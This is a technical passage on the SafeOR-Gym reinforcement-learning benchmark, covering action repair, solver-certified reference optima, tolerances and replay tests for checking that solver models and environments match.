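The violation cost also adds up quantities that have little in common. In unit commitment, switching a generator off too early counts the same as exceeding a ramping limit by one unit of power. In the maintenance problem, the penalty for interrupting a service grows exponentially with the days left, so stopping three days early adds about seven times as much as stopping one day early. These weights don't affect which policies meet a budget of zero, since the total is zero only if every part is. For any larger budget, they determine which violations a policy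 can trade for others. They also affect learning at any budget, because an algorithm tends to reduce the violation that contributes most to the total first.

Every SafeOR-Gym episode runs to the last period, so a policy can't end an episode early to avoid further penalties, as it could in OR-Gym's bin-packing task.

### Action repair

Cutting the reaction from 80 tonnes to 50 is an example of action repair, in which the environment replaces an infeasible action with a feasible one. Unit commitment needs two repairs, first to the on/off decision and then to the output, because the ramping limits depend on whether the generator is on. Suppose a generator with a minimum up time of eight hours started three hours ago, and the policy's action would switch it off. The environment keeps it on and records one violation. If the generator produces 100 megawatts and can add 30 per hour, but the action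 would set its output to 160, the environment sets it to 130 and records a violation of 30 megawatts. If customers needed that power, the shortfall also reduces the reward.

In the four-bus version, when a line is overloaded, the environment limits the flow to the line's capacity and penalizes the excess. It leaves the voltage angles that caused the overload unchanged because they do not affect later hours.

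The blending environment offers three strategies for infeasible actions, called "prop", "disable" and "none". An action would be infeasible if, for example, it bought nothing and sent 40 units to one blender and 20 to another from a source tank holding only 30.

| Strategy | To first blender | To second blender | Left in tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop (scale down in proportion) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Disable (set to zero) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
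| None (leave unchanged) | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The violation cost is the same in all three cases, because the environment calculates it from the original request. Under "none", the environment resets the tank from −30 to zero but still delivers all 60 units, 30 more than the tank held. A policy could sell the extra units, so its reward might exceed the solver's optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues used "prop" for their main tests.

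Two other blending rules work differently. A blender may not fill and empty in the same period, and if it does, both "prop" and "disable" cancel all its outflow. An untrained network usually gives outputs near zero, which the scaling turns into medium flows in every pipe, so every blender breaks this rule and nothing reaches customers. To sell anything, the policy has to learn to close all the pipes into a blender before emptying it. Product that misses its quality specification gets no repair. The plant sells it at full price and incurs a violation cost.

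When the environment repairs actions, the violation cost mostly measures attempted violations. No generator in the simulator ever exceeds its ramping limit, however often the policy selects actions that would exceed it. A company using such a policy would also have to install the repair code. Whether repair changes the best achievable reward depends on the details of each repair.

### How repair weakens the learning signal

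In the reaction, any request between 50 and 100 tonnes results in a batch of 50. Suppose the best batch is 40 tonnes, and the policy asks for 80. Asking for 79 or 81 would give exactly the same reward, so small changes don't show the policy which way to go. If $\tilde{x} = \min(x, 50)$ is the batch that runs and $Q(\tilde{x})$ is the total reward that follows from it, the slope with respect to the request $x$ is

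$$\frac{dQ}{dx} = \frac{dQ}{d\tilde{x}} \cdot \frac{d\tilde{x}}{dx} = 0 \quad \text{for } x > 50 .$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect action aliasing. The paper compares two places to put a repair that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The repair can be part of the environment, which is where SafeOR-Gym puts its own, and the learning algorithm then treats it as part of how the environment works. It can also be the last layer of the policy, so that training can calculate how each repaired action depends on the one originally requested.

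The learning signal is lost whether the environment or the policy repairs the request. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. If the environment makes the repair, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all requests that lead to the same action, so its slope is zero across those requests. If the policy makes the repair, the critic receives only safe actions, but the slope of the repair is zero across the same requests. When an action has several components, the slope is zero in only some directions. Under "prop", the blending policy can still learn from the reward whether a 2:1 split is better than an even one, but not that its requests are too large. "Disable" removes both kinds of information.

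Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. They also prove that every training update is identical for algorithms that choose actions at random and whose critic rates only states, so the placement makes no difference for them. Such algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, so they can still learn as long as some of their random requests fall outside the flat region.

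For algorithms with deterministic policies, it matters whether actions are repaired in the environment or in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues tested one such algorithm, TD3, on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. Repair in the environment gave clearly better results on all but the pendulum, where the two designs were close. They attribute this to the learned critic's inevitable errors, which can leave some slope where the true slope is zero, whereas with repair in the policy the calculated slope there is always exactly zero.

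The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, commonly $w\,(x - \tilde{x})^2$ with a weight $w$. In the reaction, this penalty encourages the policy to reduce its request from 80 towards 50. Below 50, only the ordinary reward applies. The table gives the average results for TD3 with repair in the environment.

| Penalty weight | Quadrotor: repairs | Quadrotor: total reward | Building: repairs | Building: total reward |
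|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | −49.4 | 17.2 | −16.1 |
| 0.1 | 170 | −49.8 | 3.1 | −18.7 |
| 0.5 | 64 | −43.8 | 0.4 | −20.0 |
| 1.0 | 66 | −43.3 | 0 | −23.1 |
| 2.0 | 46 | −42.8 | 0 | −20.9 |

The penalty sharply reduced the number of repairs in both tasks. The total reward seems to have improved for the quadrotor and worsened for the building, but the standard deviations, from about 7 to 17, are too large to be sure. A loss in the building task would make sense, because the cheapest way to run a battery often takes it right up to its limits, whereas the quadrotor's safest position is also its target. The best plans in operations research also tend to lie at their limits, so a penalty that keeps a policy away from those limits could reduce the reward.

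With similar corrections, repair in the policy matched or beat repair in the environment. Repair in the policy had a best average of −12.6 on the building task, but it took about 12 times as long to train on that task and 3 to 12 times as long across all four tasks.

These results only partly carry over to SafeOR-Gym. The proofs assume that the safe actions form a convex set, which rules out on/off decisions. They also don't cover PPO and SAC, two popular algorithms that several of the tested methods build on. The argument about the flat slope doesn't depend on convexity or the choice of algorithm, because it applies whenever different requests lead to the same action.

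SafeOR-Gym counts corrections toward the violation cost instead of the reward. Since OmniSafe trains a separate critic for each signal, the violation critic can still have a slope where the reward critic is flat. This works for batch sizes and ramping limits, where the penalty grows with the size of the correction. It doesn't work for the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time, which carries a fixed penalty. Reducing the inflow from 50 units to 5 changes neither the penalty nor the cancelled outflow, so the policy gets no signal that it is closer to obeying the rule. During training, three of the algorithms eliminated their violations of the blending inventory limits while their violations of this rule increased. A penalty proportional to the smaller of the inflow and the outflow would still be zero whenever the policy obeyed the rule, and it would fall steadily as the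 policy reduced the smaller flow.

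## Computing a certified optimum with a global solver

We can show that the factory's best plan costs between 100 and 150 by counting runs. Branch and bound then finds the exact cost, and the factory is small enough to do the whole search by hand.

### The factory, solved by hand

The rule that each $y_t$ must be 0 or 1 makes the mixed-integer program harder to solve. A solver first drops this rule and lets $y_t$ take any value from 0 to 1, as if the factory could run a quarter of its machine for a quarter of the running cost. This easier problem is called the relaxation. It allows every real plan and many impossible ones, so its optimum never costs more than the best real plan.

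In the relaxation, making $x_t$ units requires only $y_t = x_t/40$, so each unit adds 50/40 = 1.25 to the running cost. Making a unit early would add a storage charge and save nothing. The cheapest relaxed plan therefore makes 20, 30 and 10 units and costs 60 × 1.25 = 75, so no real plan can cost less.

This bound is weaker than the 100 from counting runs, but a solver can compute it for any model without problem-specific reasoning. Solvers can also recover the counting argument by adding the inequality $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 \ge 2$ to the relaxation, which raises the bound to 100. An inequality that removes fractional solutions but no real plans is called a cutting plane. Solvers generate many of them automatically, but the search below does not use them.

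The solver next branches by picking a fractional $y_t$ and splitting the problem into one part where $y_t = 0$ and another where $y_t = 1$. For period 1, the first part has no feasible solution, because the store starts empty and customers want 20 units. So $y_1 = 1$, which costs 50 and allows up to 40 units at no further running cost. Storing a unit until period 2 costs 1, which is less than the 1.25 for making it then, so the relaxed solution makes 40 units in period 1 and stores 20. Storing a unit until period 3 would cost 2, so the remaining 10 units for period 2 and the 10 for period 3 are each made in the period they are needed, at 12.5 per batch. The total is 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 95.

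Now $y_2$ and $y_3$ are both 0.25. Suppose the solver branches on period 3 and first solves the case where the machine is off. The last 10 units must then be in the store at the end of period 2, which costs 10. The machine still makes 40 units in period 1, of which 20 are stored, and it makes the other 20 in period 2 for 25. The total is 50 + 20 + 25 + 10 = 105.

In that solution $y_2$ is 0.5, so the solver branches again. With the machine off in periods 2 and 3, the factory can make only 40 of the 60 units, so the solver discards that branch. With the machine on in period 2, the two runs cost 100 and the only other cost is storage. The cheapest choice is to make 20 units, then 40, then none, and to store 10 units for one period, for a total of 110. Every $y_t$ is now a whole number, so this plan is feasible.

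One part remains, in which the machine runs in period 3. The runs in periods 1 and 3 cost 100, storing 20 units after period 1 costs 20, and making 10 units in period 2 costs 12.5, for a bound of 132.5. Every real plan in this part costs at least that much, and the solver already has a plan that costs 110. It can therefore discard, or prune, the whole part without deciding whether the machine runs in period 2.

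The table shows the search for a solver that starts with the simple plan of making each period's demand in that period.

| Step | Machine fixed | Relaxed production | Bound for this part | Best real plan so far | Bound for the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 20, 30, 10 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | On in 1 | 40, 10, 10 | 95 | 150 | 95 |
| 3 | On in 1, off in 3 | 40, 20, 0 | 105 | 150 | 95 |
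| 4 | On in 1 and 2, off in 3 | 20, 40, 0 | 110 | 110 | 95 |
| 5 | On in 1 and 3 | 40, 10, 10 | 132.5 | 110 | 110 |

The solver does not examine the part with the machine on in period 3 until step 5. Before then, that part might still contain a plan costing as little as 95, so the bound in the last column stays at 95 through steps 3 and 4. The solver finds the best plan at step 4 and proves it is the best at step 5.

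The optimal reward is therefore −110. The two learning algorithms that plateaued at −150 fell 40 short of it, and the one that plateaued at −170 fell 60 short.

The order of branching affects how much work the solver does. If it had branched on period 2 at step 3, it would have finished almost at once. The first two periods need 50 units and one run makes only 40, so the machine can't be off in period 2, and fixing it to be on gives 110 with $y_3 = 0$.

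The way the modeller writes the constraints also affects the first bound. The condition $x_3 \le 40\,y_3$ is looser than it needs to be, since demand in the last period is only 10 units. Replacing 40 with 10 rules out only wasteful plans, but it raises the relaxed cost of making a unit in period 3 from 1.25 to 5. It is then cheaper to make those 10 units a period early and store them, and the first bound rises from 75 to 85. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the solver's manual, recommends adding such limits by hand where the modeller knows them, because the solver's automatic tightening may not have that information.

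### When two unknowns multiply

Once the solver drops the whole-number rule, the factory problem is linear and therefore easy to solve exactly. The blending problem stays nonlinear because it still contains products of flow and concentration.

Tracking tonnes of sulphur rather than its concentration does not avoid the product of two unknowns. Two pipes leaving the same blender must carry the same mixture, but the mass balances alone would allow a plan that sends all the sulphur down one pipe and sulphur-free material down the other. To rule out such plans, the model must set the ratio of sulphur to flow equal in both pipes, which reintroduces the product.

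A method that starts from one plan and keeps making small improvements can get stuck here at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves although a very different plan is better. A global solver needs a bound, and for that it needs a linear relaxation of the product. The standard one is the McCormick envelope, named after Garth McCormick, who published it in 1976. Let $f$ be the flow, with limits $f^L$ and $f^U$, and $q$ the concentration, with limits $q^L$ and $q^U$. The solver replaces the product $fq$ with a new variable $w$ and requires

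$$w \ge q^L f + f^L q - f^L q^L, \qquad w \ge q^U f + f^U q - f^U q^U,$$

$$w \le q^L f + f^U q - f^U q^L, \qquad w \le q^U f + f^L q - f^L q^U .$$

Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. Since $f - f^L$ and $q - q^L$ are nonnegative, so is their product, and expanding $(f - f^L)(q - q^L) \ge 0$ gives the first inequality. The other three use the remaining combinations of limits.

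Suppose the flow can be anywhere from 0 to 4 units and the concentration anywhere from 1% to 3%. With sulphur in hundredths of a unit, the four conditions become

$$w \ge f, \qquad w \ge 3f + 4q - 12, \qquad w \le f + 4q - 4, \qquad w \le 3f .$$

A flow of 2 units at 2% sulphur carries 4 hundredths of a unit of sulphur. Both lower limits give 2 hundredths and both upper limits give 6, so the relaxation allows any value from 2 to 6 hundredths. In the relaxed problem, the stream can therefore hold half its actual sulphur, and a plan that exploits this looks better than any real plan could be. The largest possible error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the flow and concentration ranges, here 4 × 2/4 = 2 hundredths, so halving either range halves it.

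**Spatial branching** uses this by splitting the range of a continuous variable in two and building a tighter envelope for each half. Suppose a permit allows 4 hundredths of a unit of sulphur per period, so $fq \le 4$. Clean feed is also scarce, so the refinery can supply at most $2q$ units at concentration $q$. The problem is to find the largest possible flow.

In the relaxation, the permit limits $w$ rather than the true product, which gives $3f + 4q \le 16$. Combined with $f \le 2q$, this allows a flow of 3.2 units at 1.6%. That flow would actually carry 5.12 hundredths of a unit of sulphur, well over the permit. Reducing it to 2.5 units gives a feasible plan, so the best flow is between 2.5 and 3.2 units.

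The solver now splits the concentration range at 1.6%. In the upper half, the first inequality becomes $w \ge 1.6f$, so the flow can't exceed 2.5 units. In the lower half, the new envelope allows a flow of at most 2.889 units, at a concentration of 1.444%. Reducing that flow to meet the permit gives a feasible plan with a flow of 2.769 units. This is more than the upper half can reach, so the solver discards the upper half and splits the lower half at 1.444%.

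| Step | Concentration range still open | Bound on the flow | Best real flow | Difference relative to best flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 3% | 3.200 | 2.500 | 28% |
| 2 | 1% to 1.6% | 2.889 | 2.769 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1% to 1.444% | 2.839 | 2.818 | 0.7% |

The true answer is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.828 units. The bounds approach it quickly but would never meet exactly, because a continuous range can be split forever. For a blending problem, "optimal" therefore always means optimal to within some small difference. The factory's search ended after a few splits because each $y_t$ had only two values to try.

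SafeOR-Gym's blending instance has one such product for each combination of pipe leaving a blender, quality property and period, so four blenders, two properties and six periods produce at least 48. The instance also has on/off decisions, so the solver has to branch on the on/off variables as well as the variables in the products.

Gurobi added bilinear constraints in version 9.0 in November 2019 and global solution of more general nonlinear problems in version 11.0 in 2023, according to its version history. For OR-Gym, Hubbs and colleagues used version 8.2, which could solve knapsack problems but could not have provided an optimum for the blending problem. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the solver handles nonconvex quadratic problems by rewriting them in bilinear form and applying spatial branching.

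Gurobi 13, released in November 2025, added a faster method for continuous nonconvex problems that looks only for a local optimum. It is off by default, and Gurobi states that it doesn't guarantee a global optimum unless the problem is convex. A run that uses it ends with the status LOCALLY_OPTIMAL. The result is a useful starting plan, but it can't serve as a reference optimum because the method gives no bound on what other plans could achieve.

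### The solver gap and stopped runs

Write $z_P$ for the objective value of the best plan found and $z_D$ for the proven bound. Gurobi defines the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|z_P - z_D|}{|z_P|} .$$

It divides by the value of the plan, not by the bound. For a plan that costs 150 and a bound of 100, this gives a gap of 33%, whereas dividing by the bound, as in the earlier example, gives 50%. Comparing gaps from different programs therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

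By default, Gurobi stops and reports an optimal result once the gap falls below 0.0001, or 0.01%. That would be an error of about 0.01 on the factory's cost of 110, or up to £300 for a power system that costs £3 million a day to run. Gurobi's support article *What is the MIPGap* advises against setting the tolerance to zero, because rounding errors can prevent the gap from closing completely and the last small improvements can take a very long time.

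A solver can also stop because it reaches a limit on time, memory or the number of parts to examine, and it then gives an interval that contains the optimum. Suppose a time limit had ended the factory search after step 4. The solver would have had a plan costing 110 and a lower bound of 95, with a gap of 15/110, or 13.6%. The optimal reward would have been between −110 and −95, and a policy that earned −150 would have fallen short of it by 40 to 55.

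Both ends of the interval are useful because the plan's value is certainly achievable and anything above the bound is certainly impossible. If a policy with no violations earned −105, it would beat the solver's plan, which can happen when the solver was stopped early. If it earned −90, it would beat the bound, which could only result from an error in the model, the environment or the arithmetic. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a paper publishes only the plan's value as "the optimum".

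The gap often shrinks in jumps. In the factory it stays at 37% from step 2 to step 3, drops to 14% at step 4 and reaches zero at step 5.

The relative gap can also mislead when the objective includes a large constant. If every plan for the factory also included 1,000,000 of unavoidable rent, the best plan would stay the same. But at step 1, the solver would have a plan that cost 1,000,150 and a bound of 1,000,075, a gap of 0.0075%. This is within the default tolerance, so the solver would stop and report this plan as optimal, even though another plan costs 40 less. The modeller should either leave constants that no decision can change out of the reward or tighten the tolerance to match.

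Objectives close to zero cause the opposite problem. Profit is revenue minus cost, so it can be small even when both are large. If the best plan found so far loses 10 and the bound is a profit of 20, the gap is 300%. If the solver then finds a plan that loses only 2, the gap rises to 1,100%, although the absolute difference falls from 30 to 22. Reporting the objective value and the bound avoids both problems.

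### Tolerances

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a solver has to accept tiny constraint violations. According to its manual, Gurobi 13 by default lets a plan break a constraint by up to $10^{-6}$ (the feasibility tolerance) and a whole-number variable miss a whole number by up to $10^{-5}$ (the integrality tolerance). *Feasibility and optimality*, in the documentation of the open-source solver HiGHS, gives $10^{-7}$ for the corresponding tolerances on linear problems.

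These amounts are usually harmless, but the integrality tolerance can make an on/off constraint ineffective. The factory's condition $x_t \le 40\,y_t$ uses the machine's capacity, 40, as the coefficient of $y_t$. Many modellers use a very large number instead, to be safe, and write the capacity as a separate constraint. If the factory's modeller wrote $x_t \le 1{,}000{,}000\,y_t$, the solver would accept $y_3 = 0.00001$ as zero, and that value would allow 10 units of production in period 3, exactly the demand in that period.

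The solver could then report a plan that makes 20, 30 and 10 units but runs the machine only twice, at a cost of about 100. The environment would charge for three runs, so the same plan would earn −150. The reported optimum would be 10 better than any real policy could achieve, even though the plan is within the solver's tolerance. With 40 in the constraint, the same tolerance allows only 0.0004 units.

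Gurobi's manual uses a similar example and warns that a stricter integrality tolerance reduces the effect but can't remove it. It recommends using the smallest valid number in the constraint. If no small number is valid, the modeller can use an indicator constraint, which directly requires $x_t$ to be 0 when $y_t$ is 0, though solving may take longer.

A solver's plan for SafeOR-Gym's resource-task network might leave the stock of an intermediate at −0.0000005, which is within the solver's feasibility tolerance but which the environment counts as a full violation. The environment's tolerance should be at least as large as the solver's. The replay test, which feeds the solver's plan into the environment, will show whether it is.

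Because these tolerances are absolute, the choice of units matters. To show this, Gurobi randomly rescaled the 2,172 variables of a linear test model, much like changing some from tonnes to grams. In exact arithmetic, the rescaled models all have the same optimum.

| Largest rescaling | Solver iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | Optimal |
| 1,000 | 1,476 | Same optimal value |
| 10 million | 16,200 | Same optimal value, with a warning about large violations |
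| 100 million | 488 | "Infeasible or unbounded" |

The last result should worry testbed builders, because a solver's report that no valid plan exists would normally mean that zero violations are impossible and that the cost budget must be higher. Here the solver reported this only because of the choice of units. Gurobi recommends keeping the variables' coefficients within about six orders of magnitude of one another. For nearly infeasible models, it suggests solving again with the feasibility tolerance tightened to $10^{-9}$.

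Solver optima are therefore certified only in a limited sense. For a linear program, a user can check optimality afterwards, because the solver also returns a second set of numbers, the dual solution, which proves the bound. For mixed-integer and nonconvex models, Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that there is no simple way to check, and that the company can't provide a mathematical proof that a returned solution is optimal. Branch and bound is sound in theory, but its guarantee depends on thousands of calculations that each involve some rounding. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, in the documentation for the modelling language JuMP, warns that in the worst case a solver can return a "wrong" solution or miss one that exists.

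A numerical error large enough to matter is unlikely on a well-scaled benchmark instance. Solving the same model with a second, unrelated solver is an easy check, and if the two agree, numerical error is unlikely to explain the result. The check can't detect a mistake in the model itself, because both solvers would be solving the same wrong problem.

### Choosing a solver

The choice of solver depends first on which kinds of equations the model contains. Gurobi and BARON are commercial solvers, and SCIP and HiGHS are open source. BARON specialises in nonconvex problems, and its original developer, Nikolaos Sahinidis, also co-authored OR-Gym.

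| Solver | Problems it can solve to global optimality | Basis of the proof | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Linear, mixed-integer, quadratic and general nonlinear, including nonconvex | Branch and bound with rounding | Commercial, free for academics |
| SCIP | Linear, mixed-integer, quadratic and general nonlinear, including nonconvex | Branch and bound with rounding; exact arithmetic available for mixed-integer linear problems | Open source (Apache 2.0) |
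| BARON | Nonlinear and mixed-integer nonlinear, including nonconvex | Branch and bound with rounding | Commercial |
| HiGHS | Linear, mixed-integer linear, and convex quadratic without whole-number variables | Branch and bound with rounding for mixed-integer problems | Open source (MIT) |

The factory and most scheduling problems are mixed-integer linear programs, so any of the four solvers can handle them, and HiGHS is the simplest choice for a benchmark that everyone should be able to reproduce. HiGHS can't solve the blending problem because it has no method for bilinear constraints. SCIP is the open-source option for that problem.

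In SafeOR-Gym's unit commitment problem (Ramanujam et al.), each generator has a quadratic operating cost. The model therefore has both integer variables and a quadratic objective, a combination that HiGHS doesn't accept. A HiGHS user can replace each cost curve with several tangent lines that lie on or below it. Because the lines never overstate the cost, the solver's lower bound for this simpler model is also a lower bound for the original. The plan the solver finds is feasible in the original model too, so its true quadratic cost is an upper bound on the optimum. Using more lines narrows the gap between the two bounds.

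Solver speed matters for larger instances. Google's *OR-Tools v9.14*, a library that connects to many solvers, describes Gurobi in its source code as generally the fastest of its options. Gurobi is free for academics, but commercial users must pay after a 30-day trial. If a benchmark depends on Gurobi, an engineer at a small company may be unable to recompute its reference values or produce new ones for a modified instance.

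SCIP's exact mode comes closest to providing a true certificate. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded floating-point numbers for the calculations that its result depends on, and it can produce a proof for a separate program to check. It is much slower than the standard mode and doesn't support bilinear constraints, but it suits a small scheduling instance that many papers will use as a reference for years.

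### What to publish with a reference value

A reader who sees only "optimal reward: −110" cannot tell whether the solver finished, how precise the figure is or which model it belongs to. The following items supply this information and take little effort to report.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model file in a standard format, such as MPS or LP | Lets others solve the same equations with a different solver |
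| Instance data | Shows which demand, prices and limits the optimum belongs to |
| Solver, version and any changed settings | Defaults and methods change between versions |
| Value of the best plan and the proven bound | Give the interval that contains the optimum |
| Solver gap and final status | Show whether the solver finished or reached a limit |
| Run time, processor and number of threads | Show how hard the instance is and whether larger ones are realistic |
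| The plan itself | Lets others run it in the environment |

The model file is the easiest of these to overlook because the environment's code is usually public already, but that code describes only the simulator. SafeOR-Gym stores each instance's data in JSON files, separate from the code, so that users can create new instances by editing them. Editing demand or prices can also change the optimum. The old reference value would then remain in the tables, and readers couldn't tell that it no longer applies unless the publisher had tied it to a particular version of the file.

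Hubbs and colleagues report much of this for OR-Gym, including the solver and its version, the version of Pyomo (the Python library they used to write the models) and the processor. They also state that they solved the models "to optimality". With Gurobi's default gap, those solutions could be off by up to 0.01%. Their optimum for the simplest knapsack problem averages 1,419, so the error would be at most about 0.14, too small to affect any comparison they make.

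Run times become outdated quickly. Gurobi's *What's New* reports that version 14, released in November 2026, solves mixed-integer problems 26% faster on average than version 13, and mixed-integer nonlinear problems more than twice as fast. These figures come from the company's own tests on its internal library of models, and an individual instance may speed up more or less. An instance that took a whole night in 2025 may now be practical, and benchmark designers could use the extra speed to certify larger instances.

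Gurobi also logs "work units", a measure of computing effort that stays the same when the same run is repeated, even if other programs slow the machine down. Unlike a time limit, a limit set in work units therefore stops a repeated run at the same point. Before version 13, if a run was paused and resumed, the final log line counted only the time since the last restart. In Gurobi's example, the old log would have shown 2.00 seconds for a search that took 4.01. Before copying solve times from older logs, it is worth checking that the runs were continuous.

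## Checking that the solver and the environment pose the same problem

If the solver's model and the environment differ in a cost, a limit or the length of an episode, the solver's optimum can be exact and still be the wrong reference value for comparing policies.

### The replay test

The replay test feeds the solver's plan into the environment one step at a time and compares the results with the solver's predictions. The tester first has to reverse the environment's scaling, to find the network output that would produce each planned quantity $x$. For a range from $x^{\min}$ to $x^{\max}$, that output is

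$$a = 2\,\frac{x - x^{\min}}{x^{\max} - x^{\min}} - 1 .$$

The factory's best plan makes 20, 40 and 0 units, with a range from 0 to 40. A correct environment should return the following:

| Period | Network output | Production | Stock at end | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 10 | −60 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −110, which matches the solver's prediction. The tester should compare every step as well as the totals, because two errors can cancel out and the first step that differs usually points to the cause. The tester should also log the action before and after action repair, each part of the reward and each type of violation.

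| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Effect on the reference optimum |
|---|---|---|
| No network output gives the planned action | The action interface is too narrow | May be unattainable |
| The environment changes a planned action | The solver's model lacks a limit or a repair rule | May be unattainable |
| The reward matches, but the violation cost is positive | The environment counts something the solver allows, or has a tighter tolerance | May be unattainable without violations |
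| The reward is lower, with no violations | The environment charges for something the solver ignores | Probably too high |
| The reward is higher, with no violations | The solver charges for something the environment ignores | Too low |

A plan can pass this test even though the reference is wrong. Suppose the factory's modeller required 10 units in the store at the end, a common way to stop a plan from running down its stock, but the environment has no such rule. The solver's best plan would make 30, 40 and 0 units. Its two runs cost 100 and its storage costs 10 + 20 + 10, for a total of 140. This plan passes because it earns exactly −140 in the environment with no violations, even though another policy can earn −110 there.

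A successful replay shows that policies can reach the reference value, but they might still be able to exceed it. To test for this, the tester takes violation-free episodes from the environment, fixes the solver's variables to the decisions in those episodes, and checks that the solver accepts them and computes the same reward. In this example, the solver would reject the episode with 20, 40 and 0 units, which would identify the rule about final stock as the cause. The episodes can come from trained policies or simple heuristics, since random actions rarely avoid violations in a tightly constrained problem.

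On a very small instance, the tester can also try every production plan. All the factory's quantities are multiples of 10, so making 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 units in each of the three periods gives 125 possible episodes. The best episode without a shortage should have a total reward of −110.

### Plans the environment cannot carry out

The published equations of SafeOR-Gym suggest several things to test. None of the following is a proven fault, because a printed formula can contain an error that is not in the code.

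In the resource-task network, the scaling never gives a batch below the minimum. A good schedule nearly always leaves some task idle in some period, perhaps to save material for a better use later. If the equipment is free and there is enough material in that period, an environment that followed the printed formulas would run a minimum batch anyway. The replay would depart from the plan the first time this happened.

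The published results are consistent with a problem of this kind. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight algorithms on the resource-task network. Four ended with a violation cost of exactly 71, and none got below that. An unavoidable violation cost in the environment would explain this minimum, but so would several algorithms settling on the same poor behaviour. Replaying the solver's schedule in the environment would help to distinguish the two explanations. The environment would be the cause if the schedule also incurred a violation cost near 71, whereas a cost of zero would point to the algorithms.

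Raw materials need a similar check. According to the description, the plant can order them at a price, but in the printed equations it does so only if the stock falls below zero. A single task can never cause that, because the environment first cuts the batch to what the stock allows. In the earlier example, the stock of material A limited an 80-tonne reaction to 50 tonnes. If A were a raw material, the solver could buy the missing 18 tonnes of A and run the full batch, while the environment would still cut it to 50 tonnes.

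In the air separation problem, the policy chooses a weight for each of the plant's past operating points, and the environment rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The formulas represent a plant that is off by setting all the weights to zero, which makes the production cost zero. But the rescaled weights can't all be zero, and rescaling divides by zero if the policy chooses all zeros. Unless the code handles this case separately, or one of the operating points has no production, the plant can never stop. If the solver could stop the plant during expensive hours, no policy could match its optimum.

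Excess production was the main difficulty in this environment. Ramanujam and colleagues report that the algorithms began to miss demand only after they had learned not to overfill the tanks, and all eight finished with violation costs above 11,000. Overfilling would be more likely if the plant cannot stop, but insufficient training could also explain these results. Replaying one hour with all weights at zero would show whether the plant can stop.

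### Costs, signs and missing terms

In unit commitment, the description includes shutdown costs in the reward and gives a formula for them, but the printed total omits them. If the solver's model includes them and the code does not, the replay will produce a higher reward than predicted, with the difference appearing in the hours when generators stop, and the reference will be too low. If both omit them, the comparison is fair, although the problem is not quite the one described.

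Each generator also has a constant hourly cost. The printed formula includes this cost whether the generator is on or off, whereas unit commitment models usually include it only when the generator is on. This difference can change which plan is best, because switching a generator off saves less if the constant cost continues. In the replay, each hour's reward would be too low by the constant costs of the generators that are off.

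The blending problem charges for flows from source tanks to blenders and from blenders to products, but the printed formula has no charge for flows between blenders. The check on whether a source tank stays within its limits also counts each purchase twice. If an empty tank buys 10 units and sends out 20, the check calculates 0 − 20 + 10 + 10 = 0 and finds no violation, so 20 units go to the blenders although only 10 exist. The later formula that updates the tank counts the purchase only once, which suggests a typing error. If the code did contain the error, checking the environment's violation-free episodes in the solver's model would reveal it. Replaying the solver's plan might not, because a plan that respects the true stock never sends out more than is available.

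If the code omitted outside purchases from supply, as the maintenance formula does, the replay would instead earn the right reward but incur violations on exactly the days when the plant buys product. The published results suggest that the code is correct on this point. Three algorithms finished with violation costs between about 20 and 30, while the worst exceeded 11,000. Such low costs would be hard to reach if every purchased tonne counted as a violation, unless the plant hardly needed to buy anything.

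Signs are worth testing separately. In the grid storage problem, the environment calculates "slack" generation, an expensive emergency supply that fills any shortfall at a bus. The printed formula adds the power flowing into a bus to that bus's shortfall, when it should subtract it. The formula that checks the power balance has the usual sign. Suppose one bus has 30 megawatts to spare and sends them to another that needs exactly 30. The slack formula gives the receiving bus a shortfall of 60 megawatts, so the environment supplies 60 megawatts of slack. The balance check then shows a surplus of 60 megawatts, and the environment records a violation even though the original plan was balanced.

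If both formulas are implemented as printed, a policy could avoid balance violations only by sending no power between buses. Six of the eight algorithms reduced the violation cost in this environment below 0.1, so the constraints can nearly be met, but this doesn't show whether the policies sent any power between buses. A solver that allows such transfers could find a much cheaper plan. A single hour with one transfer of power is enough to test whether transfers cause violations in the environment.

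A reversed sign can also leave the optimum unchanged. In the expansion problem, the printed formula adds a region's outgoing power to its supply instead of subtracting it. Each line can carry the same amount in either direction, so this only changes which direction counts as positive. The replay would still fail until the tester reversed the planned flows.

The reference value can have the wrong sign. An earlier version of the paper lists the optimal reward for blending as 1,800 in one table and −1,800 in another. Buying and selling nothing earns 0, so the maximum cannot be −1,800. The minus sign probably comes from a solver model that minimises cost minus revenue. Running a policy that does nothing is a quick way to catch such errors.

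### Rolling solves and the end of the episode

For air separation, expansion planning and the four-bus version of unit commitment, Ramanujam and colleagues write that they calculated the optimal reward by solving an optimisation counterpart of the environment "at each step". This may be loose wording for one model that covers the whole episode, or it may mean a rolling solve, in which the solver optimises over a limited forecast window, carries out the first decision and repeats this at the next step.

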